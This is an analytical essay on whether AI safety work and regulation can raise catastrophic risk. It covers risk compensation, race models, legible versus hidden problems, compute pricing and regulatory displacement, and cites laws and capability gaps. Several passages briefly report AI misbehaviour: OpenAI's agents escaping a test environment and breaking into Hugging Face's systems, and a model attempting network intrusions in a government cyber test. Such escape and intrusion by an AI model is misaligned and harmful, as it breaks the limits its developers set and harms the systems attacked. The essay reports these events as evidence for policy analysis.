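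Each round, a company moved forward one step if it chose safe development and one and a half if it chose unsafe development. The unsafe choice also earned 1.4 points more per round, whatever the opponent did. The company that got further won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize. But a winner that had used unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

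The results didn't support the researchers' preregistered predictions. People chose unsafe development about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations), and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. People in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose unsafe development more often, by about a third of a standard deviation.

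The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis and is fragile. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 percent. The effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was smaller and not significant (p = 0.11) when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice while their opponent chose safely, those further ahead were if anything slightly more likely to make another unsafe choice.

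The opponent's behavior had a clearer effect. Players who had just chosen safely had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of choosing unsafe development if their opponent had chosen unsafely. Part of this increase may reflect that some pairs took more risks throughout. In a separate analysis that accounted for these differences, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

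If people tend to match their opponents, replacing a reckless competitor with a careful one should make the remaining competitor more careful. The experiment can't show what happens when a careful company joins an existing race, because every race had two players. A setback also cost only the winner their earnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but its players are language models, so it is weak evidence about how the people who run AI companies would react to a new rival.

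## Can better safety lead developers to take more risk?

Models of an AI race usually assume that developers give up safety to go faster, but developers may also go faster because somebody has made AI safer. This is called risk compensation, and the best-known evidence for it comes from cars.

### What drivers did with safer cars

In the 1960s, American states and then the federal government began to require seat belts and car designs that protect people in a crash. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded by taking more risks. A crash is less likely to seriously injure the driver of a safer car, so the driver has less reason to be careful. If drivers take more risks, pedestrians are in more danger, because seat belts don't protect them.

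Suppose a seat belt cuts the chance that a crash kills the driver by 20 percent, and drivers then have 10 percent more crashes. Driver deaths fall by 12 percent, while pedestrian deaths rise by 10 percent. Peltzman concluded that extra deaths outside cars had offset the lives saved inside them.

Other researchers disagreed. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed to studies in which seat belts and the new designs had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some extra risk-taking, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no sign of the effect.

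Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found some offsetting behavior but relied on aggregate figures, such as national totals. Such figures make it hard to separate a change in driving from everything else that changed in the same years. The alternatives have problems too, since police records cover only drivers who crashed and simulators remove the danger.

Drivers therefore probably offset some, but not all, of the benefit of a safer car by taking more risk. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post that applies the idea to AI, predicts the same for safety measures in general. It warns that the response may be slow and hard to measure, because drivers need time to notice that their cars have become safer. To argue that the effect exists, it repeats a well-known thought experiment in which people would obviously drive more carefully if every steering wheel had a metal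 spike pointing at the driver's chest.

Racing drivers seem to offset much more of their safety gains by taking risks than ordinary drivers do. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Going slightly faster can win a race, but it saves a commuter only a minute or two. AI developers' incentives are more like those of racing drivers.

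A 2000 review by Hedlund, summarized in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), found risk compensation in some settings but not others. Compensation depends on whether people can see the safety measure, think it works and have a reason to change their behavior, and on how much control they have. An AI developer knows which safety methods it uses, tests their effects, profits from stronger models and decides when to release them. By these criteria, developers are likely to compensate.

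### Releasing a system that would have stayed in the laboratory

Suppose a developer will release an AI system only if the developer estimates the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or less. It holds back a system with an estimated risk of 12 percent. Safety researchers then reduce the risk to 9 percent, and the developer releases the system, which raises the public's risk from that system from zero to 9 percent.

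Without the safety work, the risk would have been zero only if nobody had released such a system. But a rival might have released an equally capable one with a 12 percent risk, or the developer might have lost patience and released its own system at that risk a year later. If the chance of either happening is r, the risk without the work is r × 12 percent, and the work backfires only if r is below 75 percent. If the researchers had cut the danger to 3 percent, their work would backfire only if r were below 25 percent. A large improvement is therefore much less likely to backfire than one that barely gets the system past the threshold.

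This calculation assumes that the developer's release would replace the rival's. If the rival releases its system anyway, there are two dangerous systems instead of one, although the rival might also use the new safety method. The example also assumes that a system in the laboratory is harmless, which is doubtful after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026.

A real developer can also respond by building something stronger. *Notes on risk compensation* models a single developer that chooses how much capability, C, to release after other people have done an amount of safety work, S. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−C ÷ S). The developer counts a catastrophe as 0, life without AI as k, and life with AI as C + k, so it chooses C to maximize:

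(C + k) × exp(−C ÷ S)

A little more capability raises the first term by a proportion of 1 ÷ (C + k) and lowers the second by a proportion of 1 ÷ S. The developer stops where these are equal, at C = S − k. (If S is less than k, it releases nothing.)

If k is zero, doubling the safety work leads the developer to double capability, and the chance of catastrophe stays at 63 percent. If k is positive, meaning that life without AI is better than a catastrophe, more safety work raises the chance of catastrophe. The table shows the results when k is 10. In the last column, the developer has no use for capability above 10.

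| Safety work (S) | Capability released (C) | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if C cannot exceed 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 20 | 10 | 39% | 39% |
| 40 | 30 | 53% | 22% |
| 100 | 90 | 59% | 10% |

The units are arbitrary, so only the pattern matters. When useful capability has a limit, safety work first raises the risk and then lowers it, as it did with airplanes. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because passengers gain little from a more reckless pilot.

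In the model, developers can compensate for better safety only if they have been holding back, because one that already releases the most capable system it can has no way to take more risk. One commenter on the post thought that AI developers weren't holding back much and perhaps never would, in which case safety work simply lowers the risk. The post's author largely agreed about the present but thought this had a good chance of changing. By late 2026 it had begun to change, as OpenAI slowed the release of Astra and Anthropic paused the general release of new models. Those decisions are welcome, but they also mean that a developer could now go ahead with a release because of a safety method.

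*Notes on risk compensation* suggests choosing safety work that makes a developer's next release much safer without making a far more capable system look acceptable. It also recommends limits on capability, and tests that correct developers who underestimate the danger. A commenter pointed out that much technical safety work already corrects such underestimates by helping people agree on how large the risks are. This can make developers more cautious.

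### The doomed climber

In "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?", Cappelen and colleagues argue that a safeguard can do harm even if nobody responds to it by taking more risk. They give the analogy of a climber who is certain to fall, and whose chalk only lets him get higher before he does. They assume that a safety failure is certain, that it does more damage the more powerful AI is when it happens, and that safety measures delay it until AI is more powerful. They also assume that we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

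In the paper's cliff analogy, the harm from a fall depends partly on luck. There may be spikes and pillows at the bottom, so a high fall could turn out better than a low one, but higher falls are still worse on average.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. The philosophers respond that near-perfect safety is difficult, and that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a power switch, which limits how reliable it can become. They add that even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched, danger would sometimes pull ahead by chance, and the later this first happened, the more damage it would do.

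These are good reasons to expect failures, but the argument needs more than that. Suppose a failure this year would do 1 unit of damage, and that the damage from a failure grows by 10 percent a year. Without a safety measure, there is a 20 percent chance each year that the first failure happens. The measure halves this to 10 percent. The expected damage from the first failure depends on how long the dangerous period lasts:

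| Length of the dangerous period | Expected damage without the measure | Expected damage with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| 15 years | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| 20 years | 1.54 | 1.82 |
| Forever | 1.67 | 10.00 |

If the danger never ends, a failure is certain with or without the measure, and the measure makes the expected damage six times as large. If the danger ends after ten years, the measure raises the chance of avoiding any failure from 11 to 35 percent and cuts the expected damage by a fifth. So someone who thinks failure is very likely can still support the measure if the danger might end soon enough. It could end because researchers solve the problem or governments stop the development of more powerful systems.

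Advocates of mitigation accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, as a safety net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that this approach has the same human weak points, and that harm is harder to undo than to prevent. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond, but removing it takes very precise work, and some harms, such as deaths, can't be undone at all.

They add that mitigation can change when failures happen. Later failures do more damage, and spreading failures out over time can be harmful even if the average date stays the same. Suppose damage grows with the square of time, so that a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If failure is instead equally likely in year 5 (25 units) or year 15 (225 units), the average damage is 125 units.

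Cappelen and colleagues accept that fixing handles to the cliff could be a great idea. The handles would let the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so a fall from higher up might hurt her less. Many AI safety measures may be more like handles than chalk. A monitoring system that prevents some failures could also help people notice the others early and shut the AI system down.

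The third group, whom the paper calls holists, say we should look beyond the first failure. Some think a serious failure would teach people how to prevent others. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one failure worse, they make every failure worse, and that institutions may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. Other holists think the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final disaster. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a gamble, since an AI system that could cure cancer could also create a horrific virus.

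The remaining holists use an example in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack much larger, because the town is now attacked first, but you should obviously still do it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI disaster, unlike the attacks in the example, isn't certain, and that the loss of the village might lead the town to defend itself. They also suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more money, which could make the final disaster happen sooner.

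The village example shows a weakness in the comparison between chalk and AI safety. The climber's first fall ends her climb, so a low fall protects her from a high one, but developers may carry on after the first AI failure. If they do, withholding safety measures has added an early disaster without preventing the later one. The argument works only if the early failure leads people to stop or become much more careful, and the paper calls it somewhat naive to expect a single failure to end all climbing. Relying on that response is a large risk when each failure puts at least 10,000 lives at stake.

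The premise that safety measures postpone failure until AI is more powerful also depends on the measure. Some people concerned about AI mainly want developers to stop building more powerful systems, which is like telling the climber to come down. This safety measure doesn't let AI become more powerful before it fails, so the argument gives no reason to oppose it. Cappelen and colleagues don't discuss it among their replies, but they mention in their conclusion that their view might lead to bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware. A temporary halt is a less clear case, because developers may later resume and build systems as powerful as they would have built without it.

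The argument's weakest premise is still that failure is certain. The argument is most useful as a warning about safeguards that keep a system working just long enough for people to give it more power.

### When only careful developers adopt a method

Even a safety method that works perfectly could raise the risk if only careful developers adopt it and it slows them down. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* makes this argument by comparing three futures. With little safety research and weak policy, careful developers do a few extra checks and stay close enough to the lead that luck or a breakthrough could put them ahead. With a lot of research and weak policy, they adopt one safeguard after another and fall behind. Investors then move to the faster companies, whose better models also help them do research, so the gap keeps growing. With a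 lot of research and strong policy, every developer has to use the safeguards. According to the post, the second future is the worst of the three and the one we are in.

Suppose a careful developer competes with a reckless one, each has an even chance of winning, and only the winner can cause a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if the careful developer wins and 20 percent if the reckless one does, so the overall risk is 15 percent. A new safety method halves the careful developer's risk to 5 percent but slows it down. The method raises the overall risk only if the careful developer's chance of winning falls below one third. If the reckless developer also uses enough of the method to lower its own risk to 18 percent, the careful developer's chance of winning can fall to about 23 percent before the method raises the overall risk.

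If a safety method has a smaller benefit, a smaller drop in the careful developer's chance of winning is enough to make it raise the overall risk. For example, if the method cuts that developer's risk only from 10 to 8 percent and the rival ignores it, it raises the overall risk once the careful developer's chance of winning falls below about 42 percent. Slow, burdensome tests that find few problems are therefore the most likely to do harm in this way.

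The post defends its weakest claim, that caution slows developers down, by pointing out that safety checks use compute and that a failed check can force a developer to retrain a model. Careful companies may also turn down profitable work, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. But the post also lists reasons the claim could be wrong. Safety research may make tests cheaper, businesses may prefer suppliers that protect their data, and a reckless company may lose more time to accidents than a careful one loses to checks. Anthropic's commercial success since then fits these objections better than the original claim.

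*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes a milder case for shifting effort towards advocacy. It says that extra effort does more good in advocacy than in research, and notes that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did. This argument doesn't depend on research being harmful. If it is right, it is a reason to fund advocacy first, but not to stop safety research that already has funding.

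### Visible and hidden problems

A safeguard can also encourage risk by making a system look safer than it is. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls visible problems "legible" and hidden ones "illegible", and warns that solving the legible ones can lead developers to release a system sooner.

For example, suppose a system carries a 4 percent risk of catastrophe from visible problems and an 8 percent risk from hidden ones, and its developer will release it once the visible risk is 2 percent or less. If researchers cut the visible risk to 1 percent, the developer releases the system with a total risk of about 9 percent. If they instead make the hidden problems visible, the developer sees a risk of about 12 percent and doesn't release it. Dai therefore thinks that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. He adds that once a problem is visible,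 researchers who care about catastrophe should move on to problems that are still hidden.

Commenters on the post doubted that leaders would wait even for problems they could see. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought that competition would lead companies to release a system even if someone had clearly shown them that it had a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If leaders won't wait, solving visible problems doesn't hasten release and is simply useful. Dai's argument, like the release threshold, applies only to developers who show some restraint.

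It is also hard to know which hidden problems deserve attention. One commenter warned that some problems may be obscure because they aren't important, so Dai's advice could draw researchers away from urgent work. Another noted that people often learn to understand a problem by trying to solve it. If a problem is only partly visible, working on it may be the best way to get others to take it seriously.

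Another objection to working on visible problems is that it can make hidden ones worse. The usual example is preference training, which teaches a model to avoid answers that look bad to the people judging it. But an answer can look good and still be harmful. Critics fear that preference training removes the visible problems that would otherwise have forced developers to find a deeper solution.

Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without preference training and study what goes wrong. They can also train a model on the judgments of people who are easy to fool, then have better judges check its answers. This lets them study how AI systems mislead their supervisors, which may be one of the most dangerous problems. He also doubts that leaving the symptoms visible would force anyone to look for a deep solution. He thinks companies would use another quick fix, or adopt preference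 training later, when it would be easier.

This convincingly answers the claim that preference training stops researchers from studying hidden problems. It answers Dai less well, because he is concerned with what company leaders conclude from a model that behaves well. Researchers may know that good behavior in training proves little, but the people who set the release date may still find it reassuring. Christiano's point about quick fixes still helps, because a company that wanted reassurance could have found it in other ways. Dai acknowledges another defense, that researchers may have to solve visible problems before they can work on hidden ones. He would ask whether they could work directly on problems that are even better hidden.

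### Making safety cheaper in a race

Competition should strengthen any tendency developers have to take more risk when safety improves. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which competing companies trade safety against performance. A breakthrough makes systems safer at any given level of performance. Companies can keep the extra safety or give up some or all of it to build a more powerful system that has a better chance of beating their rivals. In some cases they give up all of it, and their systems are just as dangerous as before.

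Companies that care little about safety may already be building the most powerful systems they can. A safety breakthrough then reduces the risk, because they can't use it to increase performance further. Companies that care somewhat more have been holding back, so a small breakthrough may just lead them to build more powerful systems. Only a large one is sure to reduce the risk. The model can also produce a breakthrough that raises the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The model is therefore better evidence that safety research can fail to reduce risk than that it raises risk.

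Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager ask a related question in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Their model changes the price of compute, which developers use for both safety and performance, so it doesn't make safety cheaper on its own. In simplified form, the equations are:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a developer with a 90 percent chance of avoiding one has a safety level of 9. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, α and β measure how quickly the results grow with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

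Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and cheaper compute leads a developer to double the amount it uses for both safety and performance. If θ is 2, its safety score falls from 9 to about 6.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 10 to 13.6 percent. If θ is 0.5, the score rises to 10.7 and the chance falls to 8.5 percent. When developers are identical in the model, cheaper compute makes them safer only if θ is less than α ÷ β, meaning that the extra safety work raises safety by more than the extra performance lowers it. Nobody has measured θ for the most advanced AI systems.

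Giving cheap compute only to the most careful developer can fail to reduce the risk of disaster, because a rival may cut corners to keep up and the careful developer may not become safe enough to compensate. If the rival gets the help instead, it has less reason to cut corners, and the careful developer still won't give up much safety to catch up. When only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the careful developer is reliably the better choice if its rival thinks safety is almost effortless, but it may not be if the two are more alike. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims on many sets of numbers but did not prove them, and most of the cases have only two developers.

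*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the work, suggests that giving discounts only to developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than changing prices alone. The discount would reward safety, so a developer that used the safety gain to build a riskier system could lose the discount.

A rule on how developers divide their compute would make it even harder for them to offset safety gains by taking more risk. Gan models a policy that moves compute from serving customers to safety research and leaves capability research with its usual share. New capabilities therefore arrive on their original dates, and the developer can't use the safety gain to run a faster or riskier program. The benefit depends on a regulator that can enforce the split.

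## Can regulation leave AI development less safe?

Governments can enforce rules on AI companies only within their jurisdiction. If a country's rule makes AI development safer at home but drives some of it to places where developers take less care, the overall risk may rise. A rule can also do harm without driving development elsewhere, if companies it doesn't cover cut back their own safety work and rely on the work of those it does.

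### How much displacement makes a rule backfire?

Suppose a rule cuts the risk from the development that stays in a country by a fraction s, and drives out a fraction m. A share λ of the displaced work resumes elsewhere (this share is the leakage), and there it is k times as dangerous as it was at home before the rule. As a fraction of the original risk, the overall change is:

net change = m × (λ × k − 1) − s × (1 − m)

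The first part is the effect of the work that leaves, and the second is the benefit from the work that stays. Take s as 20 percent, λ as 80 percent and k as 3. If the rule drives out 10 percent of development, the risk still falls by 4 percent. If it drives out 20 percent, the risk rises by 12 percent. Setting the net change to zero gives the share that can leave before the rule starts to do harm:

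break-even m = s ÷ (λ × k − 1 + s)

In the example this is 12.5 percent. The table shows how it changes if λ stays at 80 percent.

| Danger elsewhere compared with home (k) | Break-even m if the rule cuts risk by 20% | Break-even m if the rule cuts risk by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Never backfires | Never backfires |
| 1.5 times | 50% | 20% |
| 2 times | 25% | 8% |
| 3 times | 12.5% | 3% |
| 5 times | 6% | 2% |

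A weak rule can afford to lose less development than a strong one, although it also gives developers less reason to leave.

A developer that moves abroad and carries on exactly as before reduces the rule's coverage but adds no danger. Displacement can make a rule backfire only if λ × k is greater than 1, where λ is the share of displaced work that resumes and k is how many times as dangerous that work becomes. If a quarter of the work resumes, it has to become more than four times as dangerous for the rule to backfire.

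A few companies do most frontier development, so m, the share of development that moves abroad, would probably change in large steps. If one of three equal developers moved all its work abroad, m would be a third. A rule that cut the risk from the other two by 20 percent would then increase total risk if the move raised the risk from the third by more than 40 percent.

### A comparison with carbon leakage

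Displacement is better measured in climate policy than in AI. A carbon price in one country can drive steel or cement production to another. Climate economists define leakage as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home, so a policy raises total emissions only if leakage exceeds 100 percent. In the AI example, the equivalent figure is 86 percent when a tenth of development leaves and 133 percent when a fifth leaves.

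Estimates for carbon are much lower. In 2014, Branger and Quirion reviewed modeling studies and found that leakage was mostly between 5 and 25 percent, with an average of 14 percent. If importers had to pay for the carbon in their goods, the average fell to 6 percent. Studies of real outcomes disagree. In 2019, Naegele and Zaklan found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had caused leakage in European manufacturing. In 2015, Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that countries with Kyoto Protocol targets had increased the carbon in their imports from countries without them by about 8 percent.

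These results suggest that regulation doesn't always drive activity elsewhere, but they are only partly reassuring about AI. Europe's carbon price was low for years, and the EU gave exposed industries free permits, so factories had little reason to move. A ton of carbon dioxide also does the same harm wherever a factory emits it. The danger from AI development depends much more on who does it, so k could be far higher.

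### Have AI developers moved?

The clearest cases of AI development moving because of a rule involve chip export limits that the United States adopted to slow China down, not to prevent an AI catastrophe. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia, where data centers had the Nvidia chips they wanted. Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia that March with hard drives of data for building models there, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia over the internet.

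Developers will evidently move their computing if a rule costs them enough and they can rent a good substitute. But the same companies were doing the same work elsewhere, so k was probably close to 1.

Governments can also close such gaps. On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring licenses to give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in foreign data centers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who expect delays. Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months, but could take a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing power. Z.ai had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of the year but may have to wait until 2027.

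Leading American developers would find it much harder to leave the US. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a company seeking independence from the US government would have to take its chips, staff, money and technology with it. The president can, without asking Congress, use export controls to keep the chips in the country and emergency economic powers to freeze the money. Smugglers move chips a few thousand at a time, but a frontier company would need to move millions. If it left its chips behind, it would have to get new ones from manufacturers that depend on American equipment and software.

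A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objected that the government had been letting Nvidia sell chips to China and letting companies build data centers in the Middle East. The author accepted this as weak evidence that officials might be more permissive than the post assumes, but replied that chip sales benefit American companies, while a frontier developer's departure would not. This is a good answer for a sudden departure but less convincing for a slow one, in which a company keeps its headquarters and builds each new data center abroad, although Redwood expects a gradual move to provoke the government too.

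The Recursive's *You can't regulate your way to AI sovereignty* suggests that the EU's AI Act, which critics expected to drive companies away, might attract some to Europe. But it argues that frontier developers probably wouldn't be secure there, because American companies control most of the chips and cloud computing those developers need.

Moving between American states is easier than leaving the country. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as employment and healthcare, and it became a focus of complaints that regulation was making the state less competitive. Governor Jared Polis replied that "far more" companies were moving in than leaving, PYMNTS reports. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state over the law. Colorado's experience doesn't show how companies would respond to a costly law on catastrophic risk. There is no well-documented case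 of a frontier developer moving because of such a law, but most of these laws are too new for that to be strong evidence that developers would stay.

Fear of displacement can weaken a law even if nobody leaves. Redwood says AI companies have already resisted regulation by threatening to relocate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the federal government has opposed state laws on frontier AI because it worries that overregulation will hold back development. If legislators give in to an empty threat, s falls even though m would have stayed at zero.

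### Laws that follow the product

A country can make displacement less likely by regulating the products companies sell there, wherever they develop them. The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, so an American developer with no offices or data centers in Europe must still comply or give up its European customers.

Three American states have passed their own AI laws. Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) compares them with European and Chinese rules. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) give more detail on the state laws.

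| Law | Main duties for frontier developers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess risks, test models against attacks, report serious incidents | Regulators could enforce these duties from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
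| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

These duties are cheap for the companies they cover. The RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation. A company would lose far more by abandoning its New York customers. Moving its headquarters from San Francisco to Texas might not free it from California's law either, if it kept selling to Californians.

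Some rules also have effects outside the jurisdiction that adopts them. A developer can easily show a warning only to Europeans, but training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive. A rule on how companies train models is therefore more likely to affect their customers everywhere.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office as well as to the public. The disclosure shows that a European law can reach an internal test at an American company, so moving development out of Europe does not necessarily hide it from European regulators. But LawAI also finds the scope of the reporting duty legally uncertain, so the next company might decide that it doesn't have to report.

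Laws on sales have other gaps. A developer could use a dangerous model only for its own research and never offer it in the regulated market. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), people anywhere can download it. Some laws cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computation, so a developer might also avoid them without moving or withdrawing its models. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that more efficient training may make such thresholds less useful, because a company can then build an equally capable model with less computation than the threshold.

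Governments may reasonably tolerate some evasion. Lancieri's *AI regulation* studies how countries and companies use AI rules strategically to protect their interests. In one outcome described in ProMarket's summary of the work, many countries keep their own rules and accept that some companies will evade them. This works best if compliance is cheap and large companies have no great cost advantage over small ones. Compliance with today's safety laws is cheap, but size is a very large advantage at the frontier, so a costly rule would make this arrangement harder to sustain.

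### How far behind are the developers who might gain?

Even if no company moves abroad, a rule that slows American developers may shift customers, investment and eventually the lead to their Chinese competitors. How likely this is depends on how far behind those competitors are.

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested that chip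 controls and other obstacles might widen the gap to as much as nine months.

Other figures show a very small gap, but percentage gaps depend heavily on the test. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7 percent, from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 90 percent of one set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in other programming languages, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. On the tests DeepSeek itself chose, its model was only about two months behind.

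A lead of several months gives a country some room to slow its own developers. If a rule delayed American models by three months, Chinese developers who had been seven months behind would still be four months behind. But Gan's milder limit on capability research lengthens the 18-month scenario to 30 months, and the strictest limit lengthens it to 69. If only American developers obeyed either rule, others would have time to overtake them. The lead therefore leaves room for testing, reporting and short pauses, but probably not for the kind of limit that cuts the risk most in Gan's model.

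Chinese developers might also slow down if American ones did. They often use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling American models. One reason for Z.ai's delay is that American companies have become better at preventing distillation. A rule that holds back the best American models would also deprive Chinese developers of a source of training data.

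Followers also have much less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Followers could not quickly take over all the work that an American company gave up, so λ would probably start well below 1.

The risk of catastrophe could rise if American limits on AI lasted for years. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese companies that can build competitive models. One of them, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Investors who expected the limits to last would have a strong reason to fund more such projects.

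Customers can switch to another AI developer faster than that developer can expand. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it advertised as free of national restrictions. Graylin and Rosenwasser consider the release a response to the order, and think the episode damaged trust in American suppliers even though the government later reversed its decision. But Z.ai must already have trained the model, so the order may have helped it find users without causing any extra development.

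Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Their article appeared less than three weeks after the order, so most of this growth must have had other causes, likely including low prices.

### Are developers elsewhere less careful?

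The claim that a rule would hand AI to more reckless developers depends on k, and the evidence for a large difference between countries is mixed. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on their safety practices. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The three companies that failed were xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

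Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, must have ranked above xAI, which came seventh. By these grades, work that moved from Anthropic to xAI without leaving the country would end up with a less careful company than work that moved to Alibaba. Strict local law doesn't guarantee careful companies either, since Mistral came last despite being based in the EU. (The experts used evidence from before the EU's enforcement powers took effect.)

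The three leaders are nevertheless all American, and are the companies most likely to fall behind if an American rule slows frontier development. The index found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, and attributed their scores largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that this regulation is substantial. Companies must pass a security assessment and register a model before offering it to the public, and more than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025. This contradicts the claim that China leaves its developers alone. But a review before public release may do little to prevent a model from escaping while a company is still testing it.

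Tests of individual models provide more direct evidence. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testing institutes, examined a model from Moonshot AI. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to break into computer systems, but it was much less able to do so than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

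Both findings affect k. If a developer's poor safeguards double the danger of its models, but their lower capability halves it, k is 1. k would rise if the developer caught up in capability without improving its safeguards. Publishing the weights also raises k, because users can then remove safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the model.

Nobody has a reliable value for k, because grades and hacking tests don't measure the probability of catastrophe. If k is 3 and half of any displaced work resumes, a disclosure law that cut the risk by 5 percent would backfire only if it drove out more than about 9 percent of development. The laws in force or due in 2027 cost so little that they are unlikely to drive out that much. On the same assumptions, a limit strict enough to halve the risk from the remaining work could drive out up to half of all development before it backfired, but it would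 give companies and investors a much stronger reason to go elsewhere. Displacement is therefore a weak objection to today's laws but a serious one to a strict limit in a single country.

### Rules that fall on the wrong company

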